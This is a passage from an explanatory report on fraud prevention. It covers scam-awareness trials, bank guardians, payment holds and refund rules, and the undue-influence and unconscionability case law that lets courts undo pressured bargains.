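The reminder barely helped the third of participants who scored lowest on tests of cognitive ability. In this group, those who had only read the text rated the risk of losing money in the fraudulent investments *lower* than similar people in the control group did. Burke and colleagues point out that the people who benefited are also the most likely to invest, so the lessons may still prevent losses. But a written leaflet may be the wrong format for people who struggle with financial material.

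Practice may teach more than explanation. *People Can Spot a Scam After Seeing Fakes*, from the Center for Retirement Research at Boston College, describes a trial that assigned more than 1,000 people to one of four online training programmes about imposter scams. The only programme that worked had people read simulated emails and decide whether each was a fraud, which is roughly what inoculation theory would predict.

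Similar training has worked less well in workplaces. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), Grant Ho and colleagues sent ten fake phishing emails over eight months to more than 19,500 employees of a large American healthcare organisation. They showed employees who clicked on a link various kinds of training, or none. On later emails, trained employees did less than two percentage points better than untrained ones. Most of the trained employees had spent very little time on the training page. Employees who click a bad link mostly want to get back to work, so they are less likely than volunteers in an online study to work through the exercises.

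### Telling fraud from honest offers

A lesson about fraud can reduce losses by improving discernment, the ability to tell fraud from honest offers, or by making people refuse more offers of every kind. To learn which happened, researchers need both the hit rate (the share of frauds people refuse) and the false-alarm rate (the share of honest offers they refuse).

Suppose a group of people receives 1,000 offers, 50 of them fraudulent, and refuses 60 percent of the frauds and 20 percent of the honest offers. Each of two hypothetical lessons would raise the share of frauds refused to 80 percent.

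| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Frauds refused | Honest offers refused | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any lesson | 60% | 20% | 30 | 190 | 1.1 |
| After a lesson in discernment | 80% | 20% | 40 | 190 | 1.7 |
| After a lesson in distrust | 80% | 40% | 40 | 380 | 1.1 |

The last column is a standard measure of discernment:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50 percent becomes 0 and 80 percent becomes 0.84. People who refuse frauds and honest offers at the same rate have a d′ of 0. The lesson in distrust doesn't change d′, because it only makes people more ready to say no. In a trial that showed people only frauds, the two lessons would look equally good.

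General distrust can still be worth having. In the example, it prevents ten more frauds but makes people reject 190 honest offers. If each fraud would have taken $5,000, distrust saves money overall as long as the average honest offer is worth less than about $263. Someone who hangs up on every unexpected caller loses little, because a caller with a real reason will usually try again or write. But someone who refuses every investment may retire poor, and someone who ignores every message from her bank will eventually ignore a real one.

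Burke and colleagues included honest offers to tell discernment from general distrust. Straight after the lesson, willingness to invest fell by more than two points for the frauds and by around half a point for the honest offer. People had become more discerning, but also slightly more distrustful. The telephone and postal trials can't separate these effects, because some of the households that stopped writing to fraudsters may also have stopped writing to charities.

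Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham (2023) reanalysed studies of online games that aim to inoculate players against fake news. After playing, people were more likely to call news false, whether or not it was, but they were no better at telling true news from false.

### Fading, narrow lessons and fraudsters who adapt

The effects of most of these lessons fade. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (2025), by Rakoen Maertens and colleagues, reports five experiments with 11,759 people. Texts and videos could still protect people against misinformation after a month, while the effect of games faded faster. Exercises that refreshed people's memory of the lesson slowed the decline. Repeating the lesson is therefore a reasonable remedy, and Burke and colleagues' reminder supports it for fraud, but someone has to keep sending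 the reminders and people have to keep reading them.

Lessons may also fail to carry over to frauds that look different, and the evidence on this is mixed. In Scheibe and colleagues' trial, a warning about another scam still helped, but it made people doubtful more often than it made them refuse. The reminder in Burke and colleagues' trial worked about as well on new fraudulent investments as on familiar ones. But those were still investments, and nobody tested whether the same people would recognise a fake call from the sheriff. Teaching tactics should transfer further than describing particular scams, since many scams use the same few tactics. But honest sellers use these tactics too, so someone who treats every deadline as a sign of fraud will often suspect honest sellers.

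A warning can also arrive when the target is no longer open to it. *Mental States* reports interviews with scam victims, 53 percent of whom had seen a warning from the payment platform as they were paying. Thirty-five percent had skipped the warnings. Some wondered why a warning had appeared, and about 12 percent asked the scammer. Others decided it was a general notice or a software fault. The percentages look like fractions of 17, so 12 percent may mean only two people. Everyone interviewed had lost money, so the interviews don't show how many other people saw the same warning and stopped.

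Ignoring a general warning is often reasonable. If a bank shows one before every transfer to a new payee, and two in 1,000 of those transfers are fraudulent, customers who click through will be right 998 times in 1,000. A warning that appeared only on suspicious payments would be better evidence of fraud, but the bank would need a way to identify those payments.

Fraudsters can also prepare a target for the warning. If a caller has already told her that the bank will ask routine questions, the bank's warning confirms what he said. Publicity about fraud also gives him a story to use, because someone who has often heard that criminals empty bank accounts will more easily believe a caller who says they are emptying hers.

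One reply is to teach people what to do instead of what to look for. A rule such as "hang up and ring the number on your card" doesn't require the target to recognise the story, and following it does little harm if the call was honest. A fraudster can try to stop her ringing the bank, perhaps by claiming that its staff are under investigation, but people can learn to treat that as a warning sign. She still has to remember the rule while a stranger is telling her that her savings are disappearing. An FTC review of research on prevention messages called for more research into measures that don't rely on messages, and said that it was also important to support people in debt or going through a divorce, illness or bereavement.

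## Can delays and other people stop a loss the victim does not see coming?

Warnings and rules help only a target who remembers them during the call, but a delay or another person can protect her even if she believes everything the fraudster says. A bank clerk who has heard about pushy roofers can help a customer without understanding her better than the roofers do. If a payment is held until the next day, someone might ask the customer that evening what it is for. Both defences make the payment depend on people and events the fraudster has not had a chance to study.

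A guardian is a third party able to notice or stop a fraud, such as a relative, bank employee or platform. The idea comes from routine activity theory, which Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson proposed in 1979. They argued that a theft or an assault can happen only when a motivated offender and a suitable target are in the same place at the same time without a capable guardian. A neighbour could be a capable guardian just by being at home. In remote fraud the offender and target don't meet, but the money usually has to pass through a bank, a shop till or a payment app, where somebody may notice it.

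The theory also helps explain why fraudsters demand secrecy and speed. Secrecy keeps guardians away, and a deadline gives the target less time to encounter one. A fraudster can prepare answers to the target's questions, but it is harder to prepare for her husband, who hasn't grown fond of the fraudster and may phone someone the fraudster didn't choose.

### Bank staff and the police

The most quoted evidence on guardians comes from BankSafe, an online course that AARP developed for bank and credit union staff. AARP tested it in 2018 with 1,816 employees from 82 institutions, and Virginia Tech compared those who took the course with a control group over six months. AARP (2019) reported that the trained employees stopped $900,915 from leaving customers' accounts, 16 times as much as the $54,384 stopped by the untrained employees.

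Part of that ratio comes from the trained group being larger. McKnight's Senior Living reports savings of $865 per trained employee and $70 per untrained employee, which implies about 1,040 trained employees and 780 untrained ones. The fairer comparison is savings per employee, a ratio of about 12.

Even 12 may be too high. A few large withdrawals could account for much of a total this small. Trained employees also reported more than four times as many suspected incidents, so they may have been more willing to record savings as well as better at making them. AARP was also evaluating its own course, and the course's director co-wrote the research report. AARP now estimates that trained staff have prevented nearly $300 million in thefts since 2019, but that estimate is based on the same study, so it is not independent evidence that the course works. Still, even a quarter of the measured gain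 of $795 per employee would be about $200 in six months, probably more than the course costs in staff time.

Shop staff can be guardians too, because many fraudsters ask for payment in gift cards. AARP found that an employee warned one in four people buying gift cards for a scammer. It also cites research in which more than half of targets avoided a loss when a third party stepped in. If cashiers' warnings work that well, they prevent a loss for perhaps one in eight of these buyers.

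In the UK, bank branch staff who suspect a fraud can call the police to the branch under the Banking Protocol. The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the banks' trade association, credits the scheme with stopping £58.8 million of fraud in 2025, through 12,034 emergency calls. In one case, two customers who had paid a roofing company £16,000 for guttering came back to the branch because the roofers wanted another £15,000. Police arrested the roofers, who had followed the customers and were waiting outside in a van. Such arrests are unusual, at about one for every 88 calls, because most fraudsters have no reason to be near the branch.

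The £58.8 million is about £4,900 a call, compared with the average of £6,077 that Action Fraud's *£100 million of fraud stopped through bank branch rapid response scheme* gives for the scheme's first years. There is no comparison group, and the total counts money as saved if the customer did not hand it over that day, although some customers may have sent it later by phone. The total is also small beside the £576.4 million that people lost in 2025 to authorised payment fraud, in which fraudsters trick victims into making the transfer themselves. Recamara (2026), in *Phone scams cause 28% of APP fraud losses*, takes that figure from the same annual report. The scheme relies on branch staff, so it does not reach customers who pay from home, and Which?'s *Fraudsters stole £1.17bn from victims in 2023* noted that progress on extending it beyond branches seemed to have stalled.

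### Trusted contacts and temporary holds

American brokerage firms may hold a payment if they reasonably suspect that a customer aged 65 or over is being financially exploited, under rules from FINRA, the industry's self-regulator. Rininger (2023) puts the limit at fifteen days unless an agency or court extends it (the rule counts business days). Firms must also ask customers to name a trusted contact. The firm can call this person if something looks wrong, but the contact has no power over the account.

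This arrangement combines what two people know. Only the broker can see that a customer is withdrawing $80,000, but her son would know whether she is really buying a flat. Because the son may be the one taking the money, the hold rule doesn't require the firm to notify a trusted contact it suspects.

The best evidence on holds comes from state laws that give financial professionals similar powers. According to Rice Business' *Front line against elder financial abuse*, 30 states had adopted a version of the same model law by 2020. It lets professionals act but does not require them to, and there is no reward for acting or penalty for failing to. Because the states adopted it at different times, researchers could compare counties that had such a law with counties that did not yet.

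Carlin, Umar and Yi (2022), in *Deputizing Financial Institutions to Fight Elder Abuse*, found that financial professionals reported less abuse to the Treasury after a law took effect. Financial crimes against older people also fell in separate FBI data. The second source helps because a broker who can stop a payment and call the family may see less need to tell the government, so fewer reports might not mean less abuse.

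In another version of the paper, Carlin and colleagues estimate that abuse fell by 0.3 cases per county per month by the second year and 0.6 by the fourth. They describe these declines as 7 and 15 percent of a standard deviation, a measure of how much counties differ, not as 7 and 15 percent falls in abuse. An earlier version, *Deputization* (2020), reported 4 to 6 percent fewer suspected cases. The effect seems real but modest, and it cost very little to achieve.

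The effect was strongest where older people were more isolated, as routine activity theory would predict, because a broker adds the least protection when a relative is already watching. The laws may also have deterred some abuse, since professionals told customers' relatives about their own new powers, according to Boston College's *Disabused*. If so, some of the benefit may come from discouraging theft by relatives, and the laws would not deter strangers abroad in the same way, because they have never heard of them.

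Advice from relatives doesn't always stop a payment. The man who lost more than £5,000 on a Spanish lottery kept paying after his sons had told him it was a scam. Holding a payment gives relatives and investigators more time, but it doesn't make the customer believe them.

### Name checks and slower payments

Friction is a delay, check or step deliberately added before a payment or commitment. One of the cheapest kinds is a payee-name check. The payer types the name of the person or company she means to pay, and her bank tells her whether it matches the name on the receiving account. British banks introduced the check in 2020, and banks in the euro area have had to offer it since October 2025.

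The name check gives the target a fact that the fraudster did not supply. It should work best when he has lied about who owns the account, for example by sending a builder's invoice with his own bank details on it. It should do little when someone pays a fake shop whose account really is in the shop's name. British losses in 2025 fit this pattern. UK Finance reports record lows for invoice fraud and for fraudsters who pose as banks, officials or chief executives, and record highs for purchase, investment and romance scams. Banks were improving many other controls in the same years, so we can't attribute the falls to name checks. A fraudster can also tell the target to expect a mismatch, perhaps by claiming that the "safe account" is secret.

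Since October 2024, UK payment firms that reasonably suspect fraud have also been able to delay a transfer for up to 72 hours beyond the usual limit. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the UK's payments regulator commissioned, found that firms had adopted payment holds together with better monitoring, new warnings and specialist fraud teams, so its results can't show what the delays achieved by themselves.

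A delay is most useful against a fraud that needs the target to act before she thinks or talks to anyone. The missing-cat call would probably have failed if the target had waited until the next morning, when a real vet's bill could still have been paid. In a romance-baiting scam, the worker has already written to the target every day for weeks, and three more days give him time to explain the delay. A delay of this length needs a guardian who can find out something new while the payment is on hold.

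### Why few buyers cancel

A cooling-off right puts the delay after the decision, by giving the buyer time to cancel. Americans who buy from a doorstep seller usually have three days. Timeshare buyers have ten days in Florida and 14 in the European Union, where the seller may not take payment until the period ends. In theory, once the seller has left, the buyer will notice what he hurried her past, such as a lower price elsewhere.

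Buyers seldom use their right to cancel. For Sovern's *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods* (2014), research assistants phoned 1,875 American businesses, mostly home-improvement contractors, and 200 agreed to answer questions. Among the 155 that gave customers written notice of the right, 35 percent said nobody ever cancelled within three days, and another 29 percent said fewer than 1 percent of buyers did. By comparison, shoppers returned nearly 9 percent of retail sales by value. These figures for cancellations are self-reported, and most of the businesses contacted declined to take part, but two surveys from 1981 also suggest that buyers seldom cancel. In one, no consumer had used the right after a doorstep or similar sale.

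Low use could mean that buyers are happy. Sovern told Marketplace's *Cooling-off periods give consumers certain rights to change their mind* (2024) that sellers might be offering better deals, so fewer people want to cancel. The 1981 survey found only 28 buyers who were less than very satisfied. However, about 82 percent had received the goods only after the three days were over, so they could hardly have known before the deadline whether they would be satisfied. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Consumers rarely use the right to cancel a contract* (2014) reports that many critics of one contractor realized too late that they wanted to cancel. It also reports that sellers who explained the right aloud as well as in writing were more than twice as likely to see cancellations. One contractor told Sovern's team that he avoided the subject because "psychologically you may induce a cancellation."

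Australians who buy from doorstep or telephone sellers have ten business days to cancel, but more time may not help much if the seller conceals that right. The ACCC's *Misleading and high pressure unsolicited sales practices widespread*, which summarizes the consumer regulator's recent review, reports that about 40 percent of buyers regretted a purchase and only 63 percent said the salesperson had told them they could cancel. The regulator wants to replace the cooling-off period with an opt-in rule, under which the sale lapses unless the buyer confirms it later, away from the salesperson.

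An experiment at Deakin University supports changing the default, though less clearly than supporters of the change suggest. In an online survey described in *Cooling-off periods for consumers don't work*, Harrison and a colleague gave 759 people a chance to reconsider a choice. None of those who had to get in touch to cancel did so. When the seller contacted people and asked whether they still wanted to opt in, about 30 percent switched to the alternative.

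*New research shows cooling off doesn't work* (2016), published by the Consumer Action Law Centre, the campaign group that commissioned the research, adds that people were very unlikely to confirm a choice without a prompt. An opt-in rule might therefore cancel many purchases that people want. Harrison expects buyers who really want the product to confirm it, and he would ban the seller from contacting them in the meantime. But in his experiment, contact from the seller got people to respond.

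For outright fraud, stopping the payments by default has a much clearer advantage, because almost nobody wants to continue. *Knowing when to Quit* (Letzler, Sandler and colleagues, 2017) examines a fraudulent subscription programme that the US government had taken to court. About 36 percent of the subscribers who had to act to cancel did so, while 99.8 percent left when their subscriptions ended unless they acted to keep them. According to Carnegie Mellon University, people in poorer, less educated neighbourhoods were 30 percent more likely than others to cancel before the lawsuit, but 23 percent less likely when cancelling required them to answer a complicated letter.

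### Making firms pay for fraud

A bank that loses nothing when a customer pays a fraudster has little financial reason to delay the payment. Several governments have given banks such a reason, or given the police power to intervene.

| Law | Who must or may act | When the victim gets money back | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK reimbursement rule | The sending and receiving payment firms split the refund. | After most domestic transfers to a fraudster, up to £85,000 a claim. | In force since October 2024. |
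| Australia's Scams Prevention Framework | Banks, telecoms companies and some digital platforms must take reasonable steps against scams. | When a firm broke its duties and this contributed to the loss. | Passed in February 2025. The duties depend on later decisions about each sector. |
| Singapore's Protection from Scams Act | Police may order banks to restrict a likely victim's account. | The Act gives no right to a refund. | In force since July 2025. |
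| EU Payment Services Regulation | Payment firms must monitor payments, and platforms that ignore reported scams may owe them money. | When the fraudster posed as the victim's bank, or the firm lacked the required safeguards. | Negotiators agreed on it in November 2025. Its main duties do not apply yet. |

The UK rule has the most evidence behind it. A firm must normally refund the customer within five business days, but it may deduct up to £100 and may refuse a customer who took too little care. Neither exception applies if the customer was vulnerable in a way that made her less able to protect herself. The rule excludes international transfers, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges and most transfers between a person's own accounts.

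Frontier Economics found that victims recovered 65 percent of the money lost, up from 54 percent before the rule. The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR, 2026) puts the figure at 88 percent, but this excludes losses that firms judged ineligible. The share a victim gets back also depends on where she banks, ranging from 21 to 94 percent across firms.

Frontier Economics found that the monthly value of scams fell by about 21 percent from its 2023 level, or £73 million a year. UK Finance reported that losses rose by 19 percent in 2025, but it counted claims by the date banks closed them, whereas Frontier Economics counted scams by the date they happened. Victims of investment scams may take 18 months on average to report them, so much of what UK Finance counted in 2025 probably happened before the rule. This delay also meant that Frontier Economics could not measure recent investment scams, which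 include many of the long cons that cost victims most.

The PSR says the fall was "due to the policy". Its evaluators are more cautious, because the rule covered every firm at once and left no control group. Their best evidence is that the five firms that had received the most scam money relative to their size cut that amount by between 52 and 94 percent, while the five that had received the least cut it by at most 23 percent. The rule could explain this difference, because the firms with the worst records had the most to lose from it. But firms picked out for an unusually bad year tend to improve anyway, which would produce some of the same pattern.

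Payment firms spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year, which reduces the benefit to between £17 million and £29 million. Frontier Economics would add £18 million for scams not yet reported, assuming these fell at the same rate as reported scams. That would raise the gain to between £35 million and £47 million. But losses through international transfers, which the rule does not cover, rose by £39 million. If the rule caused all of that rise, the net result is between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million. The evaluators still think the rule produced a net benefit, because fraud would probably have grown without it.

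UK Finance objects that a refund doesn't take the money back from the criminals, and that banks are the only industry that has to pay although 66 percent of authorised payment fraud begins online. Banks have an interest in sharing the cost, but they have a point, because a social network can remove a fake advertisement before anyone sees it, while a bank sees only the payment at the end. Australia and the EU have accepted some of this argument.

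### The autonomy objection

Adults are normally free to spend their money badly. A bank that holds a payment, or a police officer who restricts an account, overrules someone who has broken no law and may know things about the payment that the bank or officer doesn't. A rule that starts at 65 also treats people as suspect because of their age, although it isn't clear that older people fall for fraud more often than anyone else.

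The usual reply is that a deceived person isn't doing what she wants. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill imagined a man about to cross a bridge that an official knows is unsafe. If there is no time to warn the man, the official may pull him back without infringing his liberty, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. The woman with the missing cats likewise wanted to pay a vet, and stopping her payment would have served that aim.

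But Mill added that if the danger is uncertain, the official should only warn the man and then let him choose. His view supports a short hold, which makes time for a warning, much better than it supports refusing the payment. The decision is harder when a customer hears the warning and still wants to pay. She may have good reasons, or the fraudster may have told her that the bank's staff are in on the theft, which would leave her unable to use the warning.

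In Singapore, the police can overrule a victim by restricting her transfers, cash withdrawals and credit if they reasonably believe she is about to pay a scammer. The restrictions last 30 days at a time, up to six months in total. The government describes this as a last resort for people whom nobody has managed to convince. She can still ask for money to live on and can appeal to the commissioner of police.

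Such orders are easiest to defend when the evidence is about the recipient, for example that the account has already received money from several victims, because the police then don't have to judge whether the sender is thinking clearly. An order based on the sender's age or on how strange the payment looks is much more likely to block a legitimate payment. Asking people beforehand can also reduce the conflict. Brokers do this when they ask a customer to name a trusted contact, which lets her choose that person when no fraudster is advising her.

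### Delayed payments and careless customers

Most payments are honest, so delaying payments to stop fraud can cost more than it saves. After the UK rule took effect, scams accounted for about £116 of every £1 million sent through the main instant-payment system. Suppose a bank held the riskiest 1 percent of payments by value, and these contained half the scam money. For every £1 million sent, it would hold £10,000, of which £58 was going to fraudsters. If the hold stopped half of that £58, it would save £29 and delay £9,942 of honest payments. The savings would exceed the cost only if the delay cost honest customers less than about 29p per £100 on average. A day's lost interest on savings is about a penny per £100, but a home buyer whose deposit arrives late could lose the house.

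Frontier Economics found limited evidence of serious harm so far. The extra checks fell mainly on riskier payments, such as those to cryptocurrency exchanges, and use of the instant-payment system kept growing. But people may keep using a system that sometimes delays them because they have no better one. UK Finance reports how much money the police call-outs stopped, but not how many of the 12,034 calls were about honest payments.

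The moral-hazard argument is that people take less care when somebody else will bear the loss. It applies to both refunds and cancellation rights, and Consumer Affairs Victoria's *Cooling-off periods in Victoria* lists it among the drawbacks of cancellation rights. A customer who expects a refund might pay a seller she distrusts to see what happens, or falsely claim that a scammer took money she spent herself.

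The British data show little sign of carelessness or false claims. Firms rejected about 3 percent of claims because the customer had not taken enough care, and only 0.2 percent because the claim was false. Both figures may be too low, because firms told the evaluators that carelessness was hard to establish, and a few suspected more false claims than they could prove. Only 24 percent of consumers knew about the rule in January 2025, which is a better reason to doubt that refunds make people careless, since people can't respond to a refund they have never heard of. That reason will weaken as more people learn about the rule. A refund also doesn't undo the experience. Frontier Economics cites a survey in which 85 percent of victims reported long-term effects.

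The moral-hazard argument applies to banks too. Before the rule, receiving firms generally reimbursed nobody, so they lost little by opening an account for a fraudster. They now owe half of each refund.

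## When does the law undo a bargain because one side controlled the other's judgement?

People can also lose a great deal without being told a lie that a court would call fraud. They may give their savings to a carer, guarantee a relative's debts or sign a harsh contract with a real company. Judges in England, and in countries that inherited English law, can sometimes undo such a bargain. They can set it aside for undue influence if one party improperly dominated the other's will. They can refuse to enforce it for unconscionability if it exploited one side's weakness or was grossly unfair. Both grounds are most useful against someone who has assets and can be found, since a court order does little against an untraceable caller.

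### Gifts that need explaining

In 1871 a merchant's daughter named Miss Allcard joined an Anglican sisterhood. She vowed poverty and obedience to its superior, Miss Skinner, and the rules barred her from seeking outside advice without Miss Skinner's permission. Over the next few years she handed over nearly everything she owned. She left in 1879 and later sued to recover some of the property. The Spectator reported in February 1887 that the trial evidence showed she was unusually intelligent, and that she had taken good advice, though not from a lawyer.

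In *Allcard v. Skinner* (1887), the Court of Appeal found no sign that Skinner, the superior of a sisterhood, had bullied Allcard or kept the money for herself. The judges still thought Allcard could have recovered whatever the sisterhood had not yet spent when she left, because someone bound to obey a superior could hardly make such large gifts freely. But two of the three held that she had waited too long to sue, so she got nothing.

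Lawyers distinguish presumed undue influence from actual undue influence, in which the claimant proves improper pressure, such as a threat. Lord Nicholls gave the leading modern explanation of the difference in *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge (AP)* (2001), decided by the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court. To raise the presumption, a claimant must show that she placed trust and confidence in the other party, or that he had gained some ascendancy over her. She must also show that the transaction calls for an explanation. The burden of proof then shifts to him, and she wins unless he produces evidence that she decided freely.

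The presumption applies only when a transaction needs explaining. Without that limit, Lord Nicholls pointed out, a court would have to suspect every Christmas present from a child to a parent. Under the test he kept from Allcard's case, a gift needs explaining if it is too large for friendship, family ties, charity or other ordinary motives to account for it. In a few relationships, such as solicitor and client or doctor and patient, the claimant doesn't have to prove that she trusted the other person, because courts take his influence for granted. Marriage is not one of them, since spouses often have good reasons to give each other large sums.

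Maitland Chambers' *Kenneth Hart & Ors v Susan Burbidge & Ors* (2013) summarises a case decided by the shift in the burden of proof. An elderly mother had come to rely on her daughter for help with money. Before she died, she sold properties she had left to other relatives in her will, and the daughter and her husband got a home. The judge found no evidence that the daughter had coerced the mother or turned her against her son. But because the mother had depended on her and the transactions were unexplained, the daughter had to justify them, and the court allowed the relatives' claims, according to Estates Gazette.

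### What independent advice can do

The person who benefits will often reply that the claimant had a lawyer. The lawyer's advice helps his case but doesn't settle it. Lord Nicholls noted that someone may fully understand a transaction and still enter it under another person's influence.

Most of the eight appeals in *Etridge* came from wives who had mortgaged their share of the family home to secure their husbands' business debts. The banks had not pressured the wives, so the House of Lords had to decide when a bank should lose its security because a husband may have done so. It held that a bank must take precautions whenever it knows that one partner in a couple is guaranteeing the other's debts. The bank should write to the wife directly, explain why it wants her to have legal advice and ask her to choose a solicitor. It should send the solicitor the financial details and wait for written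 confirmation that she has been advised. The solicitor should see her without her husband, explain that she could lose her home, and make clear that the decision is hers.

Susan Etridge lost her appeal, but Lord Nicholls did set minimum requirements for the legal advice given to wives, because he agreed that the quality of some of it was disturbing. The wives' lawyers had called the existing system a charade. He refused to make solicitors certify that no husband had applied pressure, since the questioning would be intrusive, expensive and inconclusive. The precautions therefore protect a wife who doesn't understand the loan much better than they protect one who understands it and is afraid to say no.

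In June 2025, the UK Supreme Court widened the rule in its decision in *Waller-Edwards v One Savings Bank*. A bank must now take the same precautions even when only part of a joint loan will pay off one partner's own debts, provided that part is more than trivial. *Undue Influence* (Hill, 2025) now includes the case in its review of the main cases.

### Odorizzi's resignation, step by step

The best-known American case shows in more detail what excessive pressure looks like. On 10 June 1964, police in California arrested a schoolteacher, Donald Odorizzi, for homosexual activity, which was then a crime. He resigned the next day. A court dismissed the charges in July, and in September he asked for his job back. When the school district refused, he sued.

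According to the teacher's complaint, he had gone 40 hours without sleep while he was arrested, questioned and released on bail. The district superintendent and the principal of his school then came to his flat and said they had his best interests at heart. They told him that if he resigned at once, nobody would publicise the arrest and he could teach elsewhere. Otherwise, they said, they would suspend and dismiss him, and the publicity would humiliate him. They also said he had no time to consult a lawyer.

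In *Odorizzi v. Bloomfield School District* (1966), the California Court of Appeal first rejected several other grounds for cancelling Odorizzi's resignation. The threat to dismiss him was not duress, because the district was entitled to start dismissal proceedings. He had not properly alleged fraud, since he had not claimed that his visitors knew their statements were false. Nobody had been mistaken about the facts. He also had no relationship of trust with his employer, particularly while they were discussing the end of his job.

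That left undue influence, which the court described as "persuasion which overcomes the will without convincing the judgment." The court looked for weakness in one party and excessive pressure from the other. The weakness can be temporary, and exhaustion and distress after an arrest could qualify.

For excessive pressure, the court listed seven signs, several of which usually appear together:

1. The discussion takes place at an unusual or inappropriate time. Odorizzi had just got out on bail.
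2. The parties conclude the deal in an unusual place. He signed in his own flat.
3. One side insists on finishing at once. His visitors told him to resign immediately.
4. That side dwells on what will happen if there is a delay. They threatened dismissal and publicity.
5. Several people work on one. There were two of them.
6. The weaker party has no adviser present. He mentioned none.
7. The other side says there is no time to consult one. They said exactly that.

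The court described how the district could have asked for the same resignation fairly. The superintendent could have called Odorizzi to his office a day or two later, explained the options, told him he was free to see a lawyer and let him answer the next day. The threat of dismissal would have been just as real, but Odorizzi would have had time to sleep and talk to someone else.

The court decided only that Odorizzi's story, if true, could justify cancelling the resignation. It warned that ordinary regret is not enough. A woman who buys a dress because the saleswoman used every wile she knew can't return it on this ground when her best friend dislikes it. A man can't use this ground to undo his purchase of desert land because the seller talked it up as the next Palm Springs.

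Many of the seven signs also appear in fraud scripts and high-pressure sales. In one older case the court cited, a settlement agent spent two hours with a woman in hospital in a plaster cast, and she signed away her injury claim to end the conversation. In another, a property broker and four companions woke a Michigan landowner at one in the morning and told her the deal would collapse if she waited until daylight.

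### Unfair process and unfair terms

Undue influence is mainly about how someone came to agree, while unconscionability is also about what they agreed to. Between 1957 and 1962, Ora Lee Williams bought household goods on instalments from a shop in Washington, D.C. An obscure clause spread each payment across everything she had bought there, so she owned none of it until she had paid for all of it. In 1962, when she still owed $164, the shop sold her a stereo for $514.95, knowing that she was supporting herself and seven children on $218 a month from the government. She fell behind, and the shop tried to repossess everything she had bought since 1957.

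In *Williams v. Walker-Thomas Furniture* (1965), a federal appeals court said that a contract can be unconscionable if one party had no meaningful choice and the terms unreasonably favour the other. It sent the case back to the trial court to decide whether the contract in dispute was unconscionable. The judges drew on section 2-302 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model commercial law that nearly every American state has adopted. The section lets a judge refuse to enforce a contract that was unconscionable when the parties made it, or remove or limit the offending clause. It does not define "unconscionable". According to the official commentary, the aim is to prevent oppression and unfair surprise, not to correct every imbalance in bargaining power.

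American lawyers distinguish procedural unconscionability, a fault in how the parties reached the deal, from substantive unconscionability, a fault in its terms. If a salesman keeps a tired widow talking until midnight and then sells her a vacuum cleaner at a fair price, the fault is procedural. It is substantive if a borrower accepts ruinous interest after a week's thought and a lawyer's advice. Most American courts require some of both, and many accept less of one when there is more of the other. Williams could point to a clause that was both harsh and hard to understand.

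Australian judges look at whether one side exploited the other's "special disadvantage". In *Commercial Bank of Australia v Amadio* (1983), an elderly Italian couple with limited English had guaranteed the debts of their son's building company. They thought the guarantee was capped at $50,000 and would last six months, but it had no limit. The bank manager who brought the papers to their home knew the company was in trouble and did not try to find out what the son had told them. The High Court set the guarantee aside.

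*Thorne v Kennedy* (2017) shows how little good advice may achieve. Thorne and Kennedy (both pseudonyms) met online, and she moved to Australia to marry him. He was a property developer worth at least A$18 million. Shortly before the wedding, he told her he would call it off unless she signed an agreement that would give her very little if they separated. Her solicitor told her not to sign, but she signed four days before the ceremony, and signed a nearly identical agreement afterwards. The High Court set both aside. She had understood the advice, but without the marriage she would have had no home and no secure right to stay in the country.

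### Must the stronger party have known?

Courts disagree about whether to undo a bargain if the stronger party did not know about the other's weakness. Australian judges require knowledge, or at least deliberate ignorance. In *Kakavas v Crown Melbourne* (2013), a gambler who had lost more than A$20 million argued that a casino had exploited his addiction. The High Court rejected his claim and held that it is not enough for a business to have overlooked something it ought to have noticed. English judges also require morally culpable conduct by the stronger party before they call a bargain unconscionable.

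Canada's Supreme Court took the opposite view in *Uber v Heller* (2020). David Heller, an Ontario food-delivery driver who earned C$400 to C$600 a week, wanted to sue Uber over his employment status. The standard-form contract he had accepted on his phone required him to arbitrate disputes in the Netherlands, which would cost US$14,500 before lawyers' fees. The majority held that unequal bargaining power and an improvident bargain were enough, so Heller did not need to prove that Uber had knowingly taken advantage of him. Section 2-302 doesn't mention knowledge either, although American judges may take it into account, as they did with the furniture shop.

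Even in undue influence cases, judges describe the role of wrongdoing differently. Estates Gazette's *Pesticcio v Huet and others* reports an English ruling that a court can set aside a gift without finding that the recipient acted dishonestly or wrongfully. Yet Lord Nicholls wrote in *Etridge* that undue influence means someone has misused their influence.

The argument for requiring that the stronger party knew of the other's weakness is that someone who deals honestly with an apparently capable adult should be able to rely on the contract. Against this, the weaker party loses just as much whether or not the other side knew, and the rule rewards people who avoid asking questions. The exception for deliberate ignorance covers the worst cases of such avoidance. In *Stubbings v Jams 2* (2022), the Australian High Court ruled against lenders who had collected certificates of independent advice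 while their agent took care not to learn whether an unemployed borrower could repay.

### What judges treat as suspicious

Judges usually can't tell directly whether one mind controlled another, so they rely on circumstances that make it likely.

| | Allcard | Odorizzi (as he alleged) | The Amadios | Thorne |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | She had vowed to obey her superior. | His visitors said they wanted to help him. | They relied on their son. | She was marrying him. |
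| Vulnerability | Her vows bound her. | He had been arrested and had not slept. | They were old and read little English. | She had no money and no secure right to stay. |
| Haste | None. She gave over several years. | He had to resign at once. | They signed during the manager's visit. | The wedding was days away. |
| Isolation | She needed permission to take outside advice. | He had "no time" to see a lawyer. | Nobody independent advised them. | She had a lawyer, but depended on him for her home. |
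| Result that needs explaining | She gave away nearly everything. | He gave up a permanent job overnight. | They took on unlimited debts for a failing company. | She would get a tiny share of his wealth. |

A claimant doesn't need all five, as Allcard's case shows. She also doesn't need to prove that the other party understood her especially well, which helps her, because it is hard to prove what one person knew about another's mind. But looking for haste and isolation mostly catches impatient persuaders. A romance-baiting scammer doesn't have to hurry his target until the end, and by then she may defend him to anyone who asks. Her trust in him and the size of the payment would still look wrong to a judge.

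### Uncertain, paternalistic and late

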